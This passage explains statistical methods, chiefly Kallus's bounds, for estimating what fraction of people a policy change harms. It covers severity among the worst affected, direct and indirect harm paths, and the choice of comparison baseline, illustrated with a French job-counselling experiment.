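$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, a(X)-b(X))\big] \ \le\ \mathrm{FNA}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\min(a(X),\, 1-b(X))\big].$$

How much this helps depends on what the background data reveal. In every row below, 90% of people do well under each policy.

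| What the background data reveal | Fraction harmed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–10% |
| 90% of people always do well and 10% never do | 0% |
| Half fall from 95% to 85% and half rise from 85% to 95% | 5–10% |
| Half fall from 100% to 80% and half rise from 80% to 100% | 10% |

The lower limit adds up the losses of every type that does worse on average, without subtracting the gains of types that do better. It can therefore reveal harm to a group that nobody thought to name. Suppose a new version of a chatbot reduces the proportion of users who avoid a bad decision from 90% to 40% among a vulnerable 2%, and raises it from 90% to about 91% among everyone else. The overall proportion is still 90%. The lower limit is 1% of all users if the background data distinguish the 2% from everyone else, and zero if they don't.

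An auditor who suspects targeting should include everything the learner could see in the background data, even details that seem irrelevant.

The models that predict $a(X)$ and $b(X)$ don't have to be very accurate. Kallus proves that in a randomized experiment, where the chance of each treatment is known, a poor model makes his method's limits wider than necessary but, apart from sampling error, still valid. In one simulation, the true range narrowed from 0–50% to exactly 25% as the background data became more informative.

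The method requires results from both policies for every type of person, so it doesn't work for a group that the learner has stopped giving one of the treatments. Kallus also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. A learner violates this assumption whenever it uses one patient's results to choose the next patient's treatment, so it's better to compare two fixed policies, such as the learner's current policy and the one it replaced. The result applies only to the population studied, which may leave out people who never enrolled.

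Kallus applied the method to a large French experiment that offered unemployed people standard services or intensive counselling run by a private or a public agency. About 25% of those offered private counselling found work within six months, and the rate was 1.2 percentage points higher with public counselling. These rates alone are consistent with a switch from private to public counselling harming anywhere from none to about 25% of job seekers.

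With background data such as age, education and work experience, the lower limit and its confidence interval both rose above zero. This means some people who would have found work with private counselling wouldn't have found it with public counselling. But the background data were only slightly informative. Kallus's charts show lower limits of roughly 0–6% and upper limits of roughly 22–26% for the switches he compared. The analysis is good evidence that the switch would harm someone, but not of how many people.

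### How badly the worst-affected people do

Counting the people harmed ignores severity, so someone who waits an extra minute counts as much as someone who dies. An auditor can instead count only people whose losses exceed a chosen size, and Kallus gives limits for that count too. In *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022), he also proposes measuring severity by the average effect among the worst-affected fraction of people.

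Suppose a change makes 4% of people lose 1 each, leaves at least 6% unaffected, and makes nobody else worse off. The average effect among the worst-affected 10% is then −0.4.

Averaging over the worst-affected fraction of people can also hide harm to a small group if the fraction is too large. If 0.1% of people lose 1 each and nobody else is affected, the average effect is −0.01 among the worst-affected 10% but −1 among the worst-affected 0.1%. The auditor should therefore choose a fraction no larger than the smallest group they want to protect, but Kallus finds that estimates become less certain as the fraction gets smaller.

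This average also depends on how each person would have done under the other policy. In one of Kallus's examples, outcomes follow a normal distribution with the same average and a standard deviation of 1 under both policies. If each person's outcome is the same under both, the worst-affected 10% lose nothing. If a person's two outcomes are unrelated, the worst-affected 10% lose about 2.5 on average. If people who do well under one policy do correspondingly badly under the other, the worst-affected 10% lose 3.5 on average. A trial would produce the same data in all three cases.

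The auditor can again use background data to get a limit, by estimating the average effect for each type of person and averaging over the 10% of people whose types do worst. The 10% of individuals who are actually worst affected must do at least as badly on average, because no other tenth of the population has a lower average effect. To bound how much worse they do, the auditor has to assume a limit on how much effects vary within a type. If nobody's effect is more than $b$ below their type's average, the true average for the worst-affected 10% is at most $b$ below the average calculated from types.

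In the French data, the estimated average gain from switching to public counselling was 1.22 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8). But Kallus found, at 90% confidence, that the average effect was negative for a group of about 56% of job seekers.

Only about a quarter of the people in the group would have found work under the private programme, so at most about a quarter could have lost a job through the switch. Most of the group probably had the same outcome either way, so the 56% figure is not the share of people harmed.

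The finding also depended on detailed background data. When Kallus used only people's age and whether they had dropped out of high school, were of African origin or lived in the Paris region, he detected no significant risk.

### Separating direct from indirect harm

If a policy harms people, the operator also needs to know what to change. Yan and colleagues split the fraction negatively affected into parts according to the causal path of the harm. In their example, a drug affects health both directly and through its toxicity.

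- Direct harm occurs if the drug would make a patient worse off even with toxicity held at the level it would have had without the drug.
- Indirect harm occurs if, with the drug given, the change in toxicity makes the patient worse off.

The fractions of patients harmed through each path don't add up to the fraction harmed overall. Suppose the drug's direct effect harms half of the patients and its effect through toxicity helps them by the same amount, while the reverse is true for the other half. Each path then harms 50% of patients, but nobody is worse off overall. The total alone doesn't show that blocking the harmful path for each half would leave everyone better off.

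Dividing the harm between paths takes stronger assumptions than estimating the total. Nobody takes a drug and has the toxicity they would have had without it, so even the average outcome in that situation has to be estimated with a model. The method also assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both toxicity and health. Randomizing the drug doesn't ensure this, because the trial doesn't randomize toxicity. Even under these assumptions, Yan and colleagues can only calculate limits on the harm through each path.

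### Harm by chance and the choice of alternative

If bad luck counts as harm, almost any change harms someone. Suppose every patient has a 90% chance of recovery under either policy, and each patient's two outcomes are independent. Then 9% of patients would recover only under the old policy and 9% only under the new one. Even a change as trivial as new wallpaper in the waiting room could count as harming 9% of patients, if each patient's outcomes with and without it were independent.

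Some researchers avoid this problem by defining harm through average effects (Yan and colleagues cite Sarvet and Stensrud as an example). Under that definition, neither the wallpaper nor the new policy harms anyone. The drawback is that a policy that cures half its patients and kills the other half may also have an average effect of zero.

Kallus's lower limit partly answers the objection. It is zero in the wallpaper example, because no type of patient does worse on average. If the lower limit is clearly above zero, luck alone can't explain the harm. The upper limit is harder to interpret, since it includes both bad luck and systematic harm to people whom the background data don't distinguish. A high upper limit is a reason to collect better background data but a poor reason to reject a policy, because even a policy that gives each type of person the treatment with the better average result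 usually has an upper limit above zero. In the French data, that limit was roughly 20–24%.

A count of people harmed also leaves out the people helped, so it is the same for a policy that harms 1% and helps 20% as for one that harms 1% and helps 1%. For a yes-or-no outcome, the fraction helped equals the fraction harmed plus the average effect, so the auditor can easily report both.

Finally, the answer depends on the alternative. Suppose 90% of patients recover with a new treatment.

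| Alternative | Recover under the alternative | Fraction the new treatment harms |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 2% | 0–2% |
| Old treatment | 90% | 0–10% |
| Best available treatment | 99% | 9–10% |

Any claim that someone is worse off depends on the baseline, as regret does. Kallus's limits apply to any two policies, so an auditor can report the result for each plausible alternative. The operator should name the main alternative before seeing the results, and it should be a policy the operator could have used. Otherwise, the operator could make almost any treatment look harmless by comparing it with something worse.
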